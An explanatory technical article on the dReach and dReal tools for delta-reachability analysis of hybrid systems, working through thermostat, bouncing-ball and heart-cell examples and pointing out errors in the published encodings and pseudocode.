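# Delta-reachability of hybrid systems with dReach, and its extension to neural network controllers

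## Hybrid systems, reachability and answers up to a perturbation

dReach is a software tool that checks whether a hybrid system can enter an unsafe state. In a hybrid system some quantities change continuously, as temperature and speed do, while a discrete component switches between a finite number of ways of behaving. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives the example of a car engine whose fuel injection a microprocessor regulates. Hybrid systems also occur in medical devices, aircraft and robots, where a fault can injure people and where testing covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong, Wei Chen and Edmund Clarke developed dReach at Carnegie Mellon University in the first half of the 2010s. The tool returns either a guarantee that the system stays safe within stated bounds, or a finding that a slightly perturbed version of the system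 does not.

### Hybrid automata and their trajectories

The standard mathematical model of such a system is the hybrid automaton. It has a finite number of modes and a finite number of real-valued variables. Each mode has a flow (the differential equations that the variables follow in that mode) and an invariant (a condition that must hold while the system stays there). Each jump from one mode to another has a guard (the condition under which the system may take the jump) and a reset (the relation between the variables' old and new values). An initial condition defines where the system can start.

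Henzinger's thermostat has one variable, the temperature x, and two modes. It starts in Off at 20 degrees, and jumps between the modes do not change x.

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | dx/dt = −0.1x | x ≥ 18 | to On, if x < 19 |
| On | dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x | x ≤ 22 | to Off, if x > 21 |

The system may jump to another mode whenever the guard holds, but it must jump before the invariant is violated. With the heater off, the temperature follows 20e^(−0.1t), dropping below 19 degrees after about 0.51 time units and reaching 18 after about 1.05. The heater may turn on at any moment in between, and it must turn on at 18 degrees. A single starting point therefore gives infinitely many possible behaviours, and a safety proof has to cover all of them, not just the one that a simulation follows.

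A trajectory is one such behaviour, made up of a flow, a jump, another flow, and so on. The thermostat might stay off for 0.8 time units and cool to about 18.5 degrees, then heat for 0.9 units to about 21.2 and switch off again. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) labels each point of a trajectory with the time and how many jumps have occurred so far. Time alone would be ambiguous, because at the instant of a jump the system has one state before the reset and another after it.

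To check safety, the user specifies an unsafe set of modes and variable values that the system should never enter. The reachability problem is to decide whether any trajectory from an initial state enters that set. Bounded reachability considers only trajectories with at most k jumps and at most M time units in each mode.

The choice of bounds can change the verdict. Suppose the thermostat's unsafe set is all temperatures of 21.5 degrees or more. If M is 0.5, the temperature never falls below 19.02 in the first mode, so the heater cannot go on and the unsafe set is unreachable for every k. If M is 1, the system can reach the unsafe set with a single jump. The heater goes on after 0.52 units, and the temperature passes 21.5 about 0.85 units later. The "unreachable" verdict for M = 0.5 is correct but has almost no practical value.

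### Why the exact question is undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. Reachability without bounds is decidable for timed automata, a simple class in which every variable is a clock that advances at rate 1. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that adding just one stopwatch, a variable that either advances at rate 1 or stands still, makes the problem undecidable.

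Their proof uses clocks to simulate a two-counter machine, which is a program with two whole-number counters of unlimited size. The program can increase a counter by one, decrease it by one and compare it with zero. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a machine will halt. The automaton stores a counter value u as the clock value 2^(1−u), so 0, 1 and 2 become 2, 1 and ½. Subtracting one from the counter means doubling the clock value, and adding one means halving it.

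The automaton uses the stopwatch to double a value. All clocks return to zero when they reach 4. Suppose a reference clock reads 0 while the counter's clock and the stopwatch both read x. The automaton freezes the stopwatch until the counter's clock reaches 4, which takes 4 − x time units. It then runs the stopwatch for the x units until the reference clock reaches 4, so the stopwatch reads 2x. To halve a value, the automaton guesses the result, doubles it and tests whether this gives the original value. One mode of the automaton represents the halted machine, and the system can reach that mode exactly if the machine halts. An algorithm that decides reachability would therefore also decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

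All the clocks in this construction stay between 0 and 4. Its unlimited memory comes from packing ever smaller numbers into a short interval, which no physical device could do, so researchers hoped that a slightly blurred model would be decidable. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) showed that blurring alone does not make reachability decidable. They encoded each computation in a tube of neighbouring trajectories, and the problem stayed undecidable for rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies in a given interval. Their tubes may have any positive width, and they note that fixing one precision in advance does lead to decidability in many cases. dReach takes such a fixed precision from the user and also limits the number of jumps, so a simulated computer could run for only a limited number of steps.

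Whether bounded reachability is decidable depends on the class of hybrid automaton and on what is bounded. Gao and colleagues describe it as undecidable even for simple classes, but linear hybrid automata are an exception when the number of jumps is limited. In these automata, linear inequalities describe all the conditions and the rates of change do not depend on the current state. Henzinger explains that one can compute exactly which states follow from a given set after one flow or one jump, so a limit on jumps leaves a finite calculation. A limit on time alone does not guarantee this, because any number of jumps can fit into a finite span. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, report that the problem remains undecidable for general rectangular automata when only the total time is bounded.

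For the systems dReach was meant for, which have a limited number of jumps, the obstacle is the nonlinear functions. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that whether a formula over the real numbers has a solution becomes undecidable once formulas can include the sine function as well as ordinary arithmetic. A computer can calculate a sine, or the solution of a differential equation, to any finite number of digits, but even if all those digits are zero, that doesn't prove the value is exactly zero.

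### The delta-weakening and the two answers

Gao, Avigad and Clarke proposed asking an easier question instead. The user picks a positive rational number δ, and the δ-weakening of a formula loosens every inequality and equation in it by δ. A condition t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ, t > 0 becomes t > −δ, and t = 0 becomes |t| ≤ δ.

Weakening a hybrid automaton loosens its flows, jumps, invariants and initial conditions in the same way. With delta at 0.1, the thermostat may start anywhere from 19.9 to 20.1 degrees. Its heater may turn on below 19.1 and may stay off down to 17.9, and the temperature at the end of a flow may differ from the true solution by up to 0.1. The weakened system has every trajectory of the original, plus others.

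Delta perturbs the formula as the user wrote it. If the guard x < 19 is written as the equivalent 100x < 1900, a delta of 0.1 loosens it by only a thousandth of a degree instead of a tenth. Gao and colleagues stress that the perturbation is syntactic in this sense. Delta therefore has no fixed physical meaning, and a user has to check its size in the units of each constraint.

A solver of this kind returns one of two answers:

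- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
- delta-sat: the weakened formula has a solution.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved the general theorem behind this in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012). For every positive rational delta, there is an algorithm that takes any bounded sentence over computable functions and correctly reports either that the sentence is false or that its delta-weakening is true. A sentence is bounded if each of its variables ranges over a bounded interval. A function is computable here if a program can approximate its values to any requested precision. Examples include polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and solutions of differential equations whose right-hand side satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply it can vary. The theorem allows "for all" as well as "there exists", and dReach needs "for all" to state that an invariant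 holds at every moment of a flow. Gao and colleagues extended the result to bounded reachability, under mild conditions on the flows and invariants, by writing the problem as one such sentence for each number of jumps.

Unsat and delta-sat can both be correct for the same problem, and then the solver may return either. For example, the inequality x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0, with x between −1 and 1, has no solution because the left side is never below 0.0005, so unsat is correct. With delta at 0.001, the weakened inequality is x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0.001, which x = 0 satisfies, so delta-sat is correct too. If delta shrinks to 0.0001, the weakened inequality has no solution either, and only unsat is correct. If the original inequality had a solution, only delta-sat would be correct, whatever the delta. This tolerance makes the problem decidable, because the algorithm never has to tell an exact zero from a very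 small number when either answer is correct in the doubtful cases.

dReach calls a system "safe" if the result is unsat for every number of jumps up to k, and "delta-unsafe" if the result is delta-sat. "Safe" means that no trajectory of the original model enters the unsafe set within the bounds, and this conclusion is free of numerical error. "Delta-unsafe" means only that the weakened model can enter a correspondingly enlarged unsafe set. The original model may also be unsafe, or it may be safe by a narrow margin.

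The thermostat can produce such a false alarm. Its temperature never exceeds 22 degrees, so an unsafe set that begins at 22.05 is unreachable. With a delta of 0.1, the enlarged unsafe set begins at 21.95, which the thermostat reaches in ordinary operation if M is large enough. "Safe" and "delta-unsafe" are then both correct answers. With dReach's default delta of 0.001, only "safe" is correct.

Kong, Gao and colleagues (2015) argue in the tool paper, *dReach*, that these answers are no weaker than those of the standard reachability problem, and the dReal solver's project page makes the same claim. For "safe" this is plainly right. For "delta-unsafe" it rests on the engineering judgement that a design should already count as unsafe if a tiny perturbation would make it so, since no physical system matches its model exactly. This argument is persuasive when delta is smaller than the disturbances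 the real system will meet, and Gao and colleagues add the condition that the choice of delta be reasonable. Logically, though, "delta-unsafe" is weaker than a proof that the original model reaches the unsafe set. A user who needs to know whether it does can run the tool again with a smaller delta, which usually takes more computation. If the new answer is "safe", the alarm was false. If it is "delta-unsafe" again, the user knows only that the model is unsafe under some perturbation within the smaller delta.

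### The tool and its origins

dReach itself is a translator. It takes a file that describes the automaton and the unsafe set, a maximum number of jumps and a delta, and it writes formulas for dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides logical combinations of constraints. Three components share the work inside dReal. A SAT solver, which handles plain true-or-false logic, makes the discrete choices, such as which mode follows which. A branch-and-prune procedure deals with the real variables. It starts from a box that contains all their possible values, uses each constraint to cut away parts that cannot hold a solution, and splits the box when the cutting stalls. Given x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can discard every y above 2 in one step, because the square would be too large. The third component is a validated integrator, which encloses the solutions of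 a differential equation in boxes that are certain to contain them, so that the procedure can prune with flows as well. If every box disappears for every discrete choice, the answer is unsat. If a small enough box survives, the answer is delta-sat, and the box is a witness from which dReach can draw a trajectory.

Researchers began writing the behaviour of hybrid systems as logical formulas in the early 1990s, but those formulas used linear arithmetic. According to Gao and colleagues, the main obstacle to the approach was the lack of a suitable logic for nonlinear systems. Gao, Avigad and Clarke supplied the theory in two 2012 papers. Gao, Kong and Clarke presented dReal in 2013 and extended the method to differential equations the same year. In 2014, they and Chen published the analysis of hybrid systems. Their implementation used three existing packages: opensmt for the logic, realpaver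 for the pruning and CAPD for the differential equations. The paper on the finished tool, dReach, appeared in 2015.

None of this work was about neural networks, but the logic can express them. A neural control loop is a physical system whose control input is computed by a neural network from the system's current state. Many networks apply a smooth S-shaped activation function, such as tanh, at each unit. These functions suit a solver of this kind because they are built from exponentials. The heart-cell model on which Gao and colleagues tried dReach already contained a sigmoid, which is a shifted and scaled tanh.

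## A bouncing ball: from a hybrid automaton to a formula

A bouncing ball is a standard small example of a hybrid system. It moves continuously through the air, and its velocity changes abruptly at the floor. Kong and colleagues used one, slowed by air drag, to explain dReach's input format. The ball's motion is simple enough to work out by hand, so readers can follow the example from the input file to the logical formula and check what the solver should answer.

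### The input file

The ball has two variables, its height x in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, positive upwards. It is either falling (mode 1) or rising (mode 2). The file below describes the bouncing ball model from Kong and colleagues, with the constants written in and the signs of the two drag terms corrected.

```
[-18, 18] v;   [0, 15] x;   [0, 3] time;

{ mode 1;
  invt:  (x >= 0);  (v <= 0);
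  flow:  d/dt[v] = -9.8 + 0.45 * v^2;
         d/dt[x] = v;
  jump:  (x = 0) ==> @2 (and (v' = -0.9 * v) (x' = x)); }

{ mode 2;
  invt:  (x >= 0);  (v >= 0);
  flow:  d/dt[v] = -9.8 - 0.45 * v^2;
         d/dt[x] = v;
  jump:  (v = 0) ==> @1 (and (v' = v) (x' = x)); }

init:  @1 (and (v = 0) (x >= 5));
goal:  @1 (and (x >= 0.45));
```

The first line sets a range for each variable. The special variable `time` sets M, the longest stay in any one mode, to 3 seconds. Each mode then has its invariant (`invt`), its differential equations (`flow`) and its jumps. A jump consists of a guard before the arrow, the target mode after the @ sign, and a reset in which a prime marks a variable's new value. When the ball lands, it reverses direction and keeps 0.9 of its speed. The guard x = 0 permits this jump without forcing it, but the invariant x ≥ 0 prevents the ball from falling further.

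Drag opposes the motion and grows with the square of the speed, so it adds 0.45v² to the ball's upward acceleration when the ball is falling and subtracts 0.45v² when it is rising. The ball starts at rest at a height of 5 metres or more. The `goal` line defines the set of states whose reachability dReach checks. In most models this set is unsafe, but here it is harmless and contains the states in which the ball is falling and at least 0.45 metres above the ground.

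### The formula for two jumps

A ball that reaches the goal after exactly two jumps falls, rises and falls again. dReach numbers these steps 0, 1 and 2 and gives each step its own variables. In step 0, x₀ and v₀ are the height and velocity at the start, x₀ᵗ and v₀ᵗ are the height and velocity at the end, and t₀ is the duration. The formula for depth 2 is true if some values within the declared ranges satisfy every row of this table:

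| Part of the trajectory | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Start | x₀ ≥ 5 and v₀ = 0 |
| Step 0, falling | (x₀ᵗ, v₀ᵗ) = fall(x₀, v₀, t₀), and for all t from 0 to t₀, fall(x₀, v₀, t) has height ≥ 0 and velocity ≤ 0 |
| Jump at the floor | x₀ᵗ = 0, x₁ = x₀ᵗ and v₁ = −0.9v₀ᵗ |
| Step 1, rising | (x₁ᵗ, v₁ᵗ) = rise(x₁, v₁, t₁), and for all t from 0 to t₁, rise(x₁, v₁, t) has height ≥ 0 and velocity ≥ 0 |
| Jump at the top | v₁ᵗ = 0, x₂ = x₁ᵗ and v₂ = v₁ᵗ |
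| Step 2, falling | (x₂ᵗ, v₂ᵗ) = fall(x₂, v₂, t₂), and for all t from 0 to t₂, fall(x₂, v₂, t) has height ≥ 0 and velocity ≤ 0 |
| Goal | x₂ᵗ ≥ 0.45 |

The function fall(x, v, t) gives the height and velocity of a ball t seconds after it was at height x with velocity v in the falling mode, and rise does the same for the rising mode. As Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) point out in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, nobody has to find a closed expression for such a function. The constraint for step 0 amounts to two integrals from 0 to t₀:

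- v₀ᵗ = v₀ + ∫ (−9.8 + 0.45v²) dt
- x₀ᵗ = x₀ + ∫ v dt

In the text that dReach passes to dReal, the keyword `integral` expresses this constraint and `forall_t` expresses the invariant.

Every solution of the formula describes a trajectory. In one, the ball starts at 5 metres, lands after 1.40 seconds at 4.64 m/s, leaves the floor at 4.18 m/s and reaches its highest point of 0.65 metres after another 0.35 seconds. It then enters the falling mode, where t₂ = 0 already satisfies the goal. The goal constraint applies only to the end of step 2, but because t₂ can take any value from 0 to 3, it covers every moment of the last fall.

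The formula grows linearly with the depth. Each step needs six variables: the ball's height and velocity at the start and at the end, the duration, and the mode. The benchmark tables of Gao and colleagues list 66 variables at depth 10 (eleven steps) and 126 at depth 20.

### The answer at each depth

The drag equations have an exact solution for a single fall or rise. A ball dropped from height h next rises to

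h′ = (1/0.9) · ln(1 + 0.81(1 − e^(−0.9h))).

Dropped from 5 metres, the ball rebounds to about 0.65 metres and then to 0.34. From 15 metres the rebounds would still reach only 0.66 and 0.34 metres, because drag limits the ball's speed to 4.67 m/s. The goal is therefore reachable at depth 2 but unreachable at depth 4 and beyond. It is also unreachable at every odd depth, where the ball ends in the rising mode.

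The goal is trivially reachable at depth 0, because the ball starts in the falling mode at 5 metres or more. According to *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal* (Bae, Kong and Gao, 2015), the analysis raises the depth step by step from 0, so it would stop at a witness in which the ball has not yet moved. To check for a later bounce, the user sets the minimum depth with `-l` and the maximum with `-k`.

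The dReal website shows a run at depth 10 with a delta of 0.1. The solver returned delta-sat with a starting height between 8.72 and 8.73 metres, from which the ball reaches 0.45 metres after five bounces. With a delta this large, the result could be a false alarm. The formula on the website uses drag proportional to v instead of v², and under that model a ball starting at 8.72 metres rises to 0.453 metres on the fifth rebound. The witness is therefore close to a real trajectory that reaches the goal, though it exceeds the required height by only 3 millimetres.

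*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao et al.) reports delta-sat for a ball at depth 20 and unsat at depth 40. The ball in the file above could not give delta-sat at depth 20, so the paper's benchmark must have used a bouncier ball or a lower goal.

### Trajectories that leave the declared ranges

The drag terms in the published file have the wrong signs, so drag speeds the ball up. Kong and colleagues kept these signs in their conference slides, and Gao and colleagues made the same mistake in their own description of the ball. The file on dReal's website has the correct signs.

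The sign error shows what happens when a trajectory leaves the declared ranges. With the published signs, a falling ball passes 18 m/s after about 3.1 metres, and a ball dropped from 5 metres would hit the floor at 44 m/s. But the formula admits only velocities between −18 and 18, so no values satisfy both the range and the landing condition x₀ᵗ = 0. For a small delta, the only correct answer at depth 1 or more is therefore unsat. If the goal were "the ball touches the floor", dReach would have to report the system as safe.

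This answer is correct by the definitions that Gao and colleagues use, in which a trajectory is a path inside the declared box of values. A ball that leaves the box has no trajectory from then on, whatever it would do in reality. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* also assumes that the differential equations never carry a point of the box out of it, which the person who writes the file must ensure. An unsat answer comes with no trajectory to inspect, so the user gets no hint that the range was the cause. Systems with learned controllers can also be vacuously safe in this way.

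Widening the velocity range to [−50, 50] would still leave the published model unsat at depth 2. The ball would then land and leave the floor at about 40 m/s, but the reversed drag would outweigh gravity and accelerate it upwards until it passed the ceiling of 15 metres. It would therefore never reach the top of a bounce.

The time limit also excludes trajectories, as it did for the thermostat. In the corrected model, a ball that starts above 12.5 metres needs more than 3 seconds to reach the floor, so it has no trajectory with a bounce. This exclusion is harmless here, because such a ball would rebound no higher than 0.66 metres.

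A user can check whether a variable's range is wide enough by making the edge of the range the goal. For the published ball, the goal "falling at 17.9 m/s or more" is reachable at depth 0, which shows that the range is too narrow. The check works because a continuous flow has to come near the edge before crossing it, but the check can miss a reset that moves a variable straight out of the range.

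Very wide ranges, however, slow the solver down. Gao and colleagues note that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the ranges. A related solver, iSAT3, also requires a range for every variable, and the University of Freiburg's *iSAT3 manual* (2016) advises users to keep ranges small to reduce solving time. A user who keeps ranges small without checking their edges risks a "safe" verdict that covers only part of the system's behaviour.

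### One mode per step

The ball can only alternate between falling and rising, so dReach can write the sequence of modes into the formula. Most automata allow more than one next mode at a jump, and the general formula leaves that choice to the solver. For every step i and mode q, the formula has a Boolean variable b(q, i) that is true if the system is in mode q during step i. At each jump, it lists every pair of modes q and q′ as an alternative, and each pair has its own guard, reset and next flow.

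The Boolean variables tie consecutive steps together. Without them, the solver could choose "falling to rising" for one jump and "falling to rising" again for the next, although the ball would have to be falling in between. Gao and colleagues prevent this with a condition that they call "enforce". For a jump from q to q′ at the end of step i, it should be:

b(q, i) ∧ b(q′, i+1) ∧ ¬b(p, i) for every p ≠ q ∧ ¬b(p′, i+1) for every p′ ≠ q′

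The paper has ¬b(q′, i+1) where it should have b(q′, i+1). The same formula elsewhere requires b(q′, i+1) to be true, so the negation makes the formula contradictory at every depth above 0, and every system would count as "safe" after its first jump. The error does not affect the formulas that dReach generates, because they use one numerical variable per step to hold the number of the mode instead of these Booleans.

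An earlier version of the theory, *Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)* by Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), used a separate copy of the continuous variables for each mode. The paper acknowledges that listing every path through m modes in k jumps takes exponentially many copies, because there are m^(k+1) such paths. With shared variables and a marker for the mode, the formula grows only in proportion to k.

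When several automata run in parallel, each combination of their modes counts as a mode of the whole system, so the number of modes can still grow rapidly. Bae and colleagues added two keywords to dReal for writing each automaton's part of the differential equations separately, so the formula grows with the sum of the mode counts instead of their product. For two connected water tanks at depth 3, this cut the solving time from 22,688 seconds to 8 seconds.

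### Invariants at every moment

An invariant has to hold throughout a flow, so checking it only at the start and end may not be enough. If a single mode covered a ball's whole flight, with the invariant x ≤ 1, a ball that left the floor and landed again would satisfy the invariant at both ends even if it rose to 3 metres in between. According to Cimatti, Mover and Tonetta's *Quantifier-free encoding of invariants for hybrid systems*, checking both ends is enough when the variables change linearly with time and the invariant describes a convex set. It is also enough for the two-mode ball, because its height and velocity each only increase or only decrease during a step.

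For other systems, Cimatti and colleagues split a flow at the moments when the quantity in the invariant changes direction, and check the invariant at the ends of each piece. This removes the "for all times" condition, which most solvers cannot handle, but it works only for certain classes of dynamics. dReach keeps the condition and passes it to dReal.

The condition is too strict if a flow is nondeterministic, meaning that the same start can lead to different states after the same time. Consider a cart that starts at position 0 and may move at any speed between −1 and 1, in a mode with the invariant x ≤ 1. The cart can stay in this mode for 2 seconds by standing still. However, the formula of Gao and colleagues requires every state that the cart could have reached by then to satisfy the invariant. A cart moving forward at full speed would pass x = 1 after 1 second, so the formula rules out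 any longer stay, even for a cart that stands still. If the unsafe set is reachable only after 2 seconds in this mode, the result is unsat and the "safe" verdict is wrong.

A correct formula would require that some trajectory satisfies the invariant at all times. That means quantifying over functions of time, but the logic behind dReal quantifies only over numbers. To work around this, Gao and colleagues proposed a formula in their 2013 report that required, for any two moments of the flow, suitable states at both and a flow leading from one to the other. But the formula chose these states separately for each pair of moments, so they did not all have to lie on one trajectory. The 2014 paper dropped this encoding and conjectured that the condition cannot, in general, be expressed by quantifying only over numbers.

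The 2014 paper assumes instead that invariants are strictly imposed, which means that for any start and any time, either all the states the system could have reached satisfy the invariant or none of them does. Checking them all is then harmless. Every deterministic flow meets this condition, since it has only one state to check at each time. The cart violates it, so a user with such a model cannot rely on the "safe" verdict.

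The way the paper writes the invariant also affects the delta-sat answer. The paper requires that if the flow is at x at time t, then x satisfies the invariant. This implication holds whenever its "if" part is false, which for a deterministic flow y(t) means |x − y(t)| > 0. Delta-weakening turns this into |x − y(t)| > −δ, which is true for every x. If the weakened formula is taken literally, its invariants therefore have no effect, and a delta-sat answer would guarantee less than the paper states. A "safe" answer is unaffected because it concerns the original formula. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* avoids the problem by applying the invariant directly to y(t), as in the table for the ball, so weakening loosens the invariant only by delta.

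### Decidability and its cost

With these conditions in place, Gao and colleagues proved that bounded reachability is decidable up to delta. Their theorem covers every hybrid automaton that

- has bounded variables,
- uses only computable functions,
- has strictly imposed invariants, and
- has well-defined flows, meaning that a continuous path inside the box connects the start and end of each flow.

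The result holds for any unsafe set, any k and M and any positive rational delta.

One of the proof's two parts shows by induction on the number of jumps that the formula for depth i is true exactly when some trajectory reaches the unsafe set after i jumps. A solution for no jumps gives a single flow. A solution for i jumps consists of a solution for i − 1 jumps plus one more jump and flow, which extend the trajectory built so far. Conversely, if a trajectory reaches the unsafe set after i jumps, the start and end points of its flows give values that satisfy the formula.

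The other part applies the theorem of *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* to each formula from depth 0 to depth k. This works because every variable has a range and every duration is at most M. The appendix of the 2014 paper gives the induction only for the original formula and describes the extension to the weakened formula as easy. Because of the problem with the implication, that extension needs the invariant in the form that *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* uses.

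How hard the problem is depends on the invariants and the functions in the model. Without invariants, and with functions that a computer can approximate in polynomial time, the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check given a suitable hint. Zufferey (2016) explains in lecture slides that the hint is a small enough box around a solution, which interval arithmetic can confirm in polynomial time. To show that no solution exists, a solver may have to check that exponentially many small boxes contain no solution.

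Invariants add a "for all" after the "there exists", which moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP. For functions that are harder to compute, both results hold relative to those functions, as if the computer could look up their values in one step. Gao and colleagues conclude that for polynomial hybrid automata the problem ranges from NP-complete to complete for the second level.

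Differential equations make the problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Gao and colleagues note in their 2013 report that computing the solution of even one Lipschitz-continuous differential equation is PSPACE-complete in general. The extra "for all" then doesn't change the complexity class, because a machine with polynomial memory can try all the values one after another.

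These are worst cases, and particular models can be far easier. On the bouncing-ball benchmark in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, with delta set to 0.01, dReal took 0.57 seconds to find a witness at depth 20 and 0.27 seconds to show that there was none at depth 40.

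## Atrial fibrillation: how the solver handles differential equations

Atrial fibrillation is a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, Gao and colleagues used a model of a single heart cell from earlier research on this disorder as their largest test of dReal. Unlike the bouncing ball's equations, the heart cell's equations have no exact solution that a reader could use to check the solver's answers.

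The model has four state variables. The voltage across the cell's membrane is u, while v, w and s describe channels that let charged particles through. In one of its modes, the variables follow these equations, in which all the other symbols are constants except g_so(u), a function of the voltage:

- du/dt = e + (u − θ_v)(u_u − u)·v·g_fi + w·s·g_si − g_so(u)
- ds/dt = g_s2 / (1 + e^(−2k(u − u_s))) − g_s2·s
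- dv/dt = −g_v·v
- dw/dt = −g_w·w

The fraction in the equation for s is a sigmoid. It acts as a gradual switch, rising from near 0 to near g_s2 as the voltage passes u_s.

### One constraint, three unknowns

If the right-hand side of a differential equation satisfies a Lipschitz condition, each starting state x₀ leads to exactly one state after time t. Calling that state y(t, x₀), the solver can treat the whole flow as a single constraint:

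x_t = y(t, x₀)

The constraint links the start state x₀, the duration t and the end state x_t. A simulation computes the end state from a known start, but the constraint can be used in either direction. Gao and colleagues point out that the same kind of formula covers problems in which the user knows part of the end state and wants the start, or has measurements and wants the parameters that produced them.

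At any point in its search, dReal knows an interval for the duration and a box for each of the two states. It can use any two of these to shrink the remaining one:

- Forward pruning computes which states the flow can reach from the start box, and removes all others from the end box.
- Time pruning removes the durations after which no reachable state lies in the end box.
- Backward pruning runs the flow in reverse from the end box, by changing the sign of the right-hand side, and removes every start state that the reversed flow cannot reach.

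dReal repeats the three steps in this order until none of them changes anything, which is called a fixed point.

Take the equation dx/dt = −x, whose solution is x₀e^(−t). Suppose x starts between 1 and 2, flows for at most 1 time unit and ends between 1.5 and 3.

| Step | Calculation | Start | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [1.5, 3] |
| Forward | the flow reaches [0.368, 2] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [1.5, 2] |
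| Time | 2e^(−t) ≥ 1.5 requires t ≤ 0.288 | [1, 2] | [0, 0.288] | [1.5, 2] |
| Backward | the reversed flow reaches [1.5, 2.667] | [1.5, 2] | [0, 0.288] | [1.5, 2] |

A second round of pruning changes nothing. The box still contains combinations that are not solutions, such as a start at 1.5 and an end at 2, which is impossible because x can only fall. Pruning cannot remove them because it treats each interval separately, so the solver has to split the box. If it keeps the lower half of the start interval, [1.5, 1.75], another round of pruning cuts the maximum duration to 0.154 and the end interval to [1.5, 1.75].

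Now suppose x must end between 2.5 and 3. The flow never takes x above 2, so forward pruning removes every possible end state and the solver returns unsat after one step.

For most equations the solver has no formula like x₀e^(−t), so it divides the duration into short slices. For each slice it computes an enclosure, a box that contains every state the flow can reach during that slice. Kong's lecture slides, *δ-Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems*, show this as a chain of small boxes along the time axis. With slices of 0.1, time pruning in the example would keep durations up to 0.3 instead of 0.288. This slightly wider range adds some work but loses no solution.

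The pseudocode that Gao and colleagues published for this procedure loses solutions if a programmer follows it literally. The forward-pruning loop stops before the last slice, so in the example it would consider durations only up to 0.9. If x had to end between 0.37 and 0.4, the solver would return unsat, although x reaches 0.387 after 0.95 time units when it starts at 1. The time-pruning loop never moves past a slice that it keeps. The paper's mathematical definitions, on which the proofs rest, have neither fault.

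### When pruning gives a correct answer

Whether the solver's answers are right depends on what pruning may and may not do to a box. To state this precisely, Gao and colleagues write each constraint as f = 0. For a flow, f is y(t, x₀) − x_t. The solver evaluates f on a whole box at once using interval arithmetic, which gives a range that contains every value of f on the box and may be wider than necessary. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures*, Gao and colleagues call a pruning operator well-defined if it meets three conditions:

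- The pruned box lies inside the original box.
- The pruned box contains every solution that the original box contained.
- If the pruned box is not empty, the computed range of f on it contains zero.

Branch and prune is provably delta-complete exactly when its pruning is well-defined. Delta-complete means that it always stops with a correct answer, either unsat or delta-sat. The search stops because splitting makes boxes smaller and pruning never makes them larger. When the answer is unsat, pruning has eliminated every part of the original box. Since pruning never removes a solution, the box contained none. When the answer is delta-sat, a very small box survived pruning, and the computed range of f on it contains zero. Since f varies little on such a small box, all its values there lie within delta of zero, so any point in the box satisfies the weakened formula.

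The proof also shows how the solver can fail without each condition. If the pruning operator always returned the initial box, the search would never end, and if it emptied every box, every answer would be unsat. The condition on the range of f prevents a less obvious failure. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no solution between −1 and 1, but an operator could shrink this interval to the single point 1. This would meet the other two conditions, since it neither enlarges the box nor loses a solution, yet the solver would report delta-sat at a point where the left side equals 2.

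The argument for delta-sat has a gap because it treats the computed range as exact, but interval arithmetic can produce a range that contains zero when f itself stays away from zero. In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, Gao and colleagues therefore require that the computed range narrow in proportion to the box until it is no wider than delta. They credit Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle, who had worked on a similar solver, with pointing out the difficulties that led to this requirement. They also changed the stopping rule, so the solver now keeps splitting until the computed range of every constraint is narrower than delta. If such a range contains zero, it cannot include any value further than delta from zero, so the delta-sat answer is correct even if the range is not exact.

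In the example, the fixed point is still far from this. On the box with start [1.5, 2], duration [0, 0.288] and end [1.5, 2], the difference x₀e^(−t) − x_t ranges from −0.875 to 0.5. With delta at 0.001, a solver that always keeps the lower half of the start interval must split eleven times, pruning after each split, before the range is narrow enough.

Pruning with a flow must also be well-defined. Forward pruning keeps only the part of the end box that overlaps an enclosure of the reachable states. The overlap is no larger than the end box, and it keeps every solution because the enclosure contains every reachable state. If the overlap is not empty, some value lies in both boxes, so the range of their difference contains zero. Gao and colleagues give this proof for forward pruning and state that the proofs for the other two steps are similar. Their earlier 2012 paper used only forward pruning.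 *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) extended the same conditions to formulas with "for all" over variables other than time.

### Invariants and bounds on derivatives

Although invariants make the problem harder in theory, they can strengthen pruning in practice because they exclude states that the flow could otherwise reach. Suppose the example had the invariant x ≥ 1.8 and no condition on the final state. The solver would immediately prune all starting values below 1.8. It would also prune all durations longer than 0.105 time units, because even a trajectory starting at 2 falls to 1.8 by then.

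If an invariant only gives each variable a range, the solver can intersect the enclosures with those ranges. For more complicated invariants, Gao and colleagues suggest calling the solver recursively on the invariant.

The paper's formal definition of this kind of pruning tests the invariant only on the states at the start and end of the flow, so it would miss a ball that rises too high and lands again. To exclude such a trajectory, the solver has to follow the flow slice by slice and discard all later times once every state in a slice violates the invariant. The paper's text describes this procedure, but its theorem covers only the three basic pruning steps. A solver that used the definition as written would still give correct unsat answers, because its only error would be to remove too little. However, its delta-sat answers could include trajectories that violate the invariant along the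 way.

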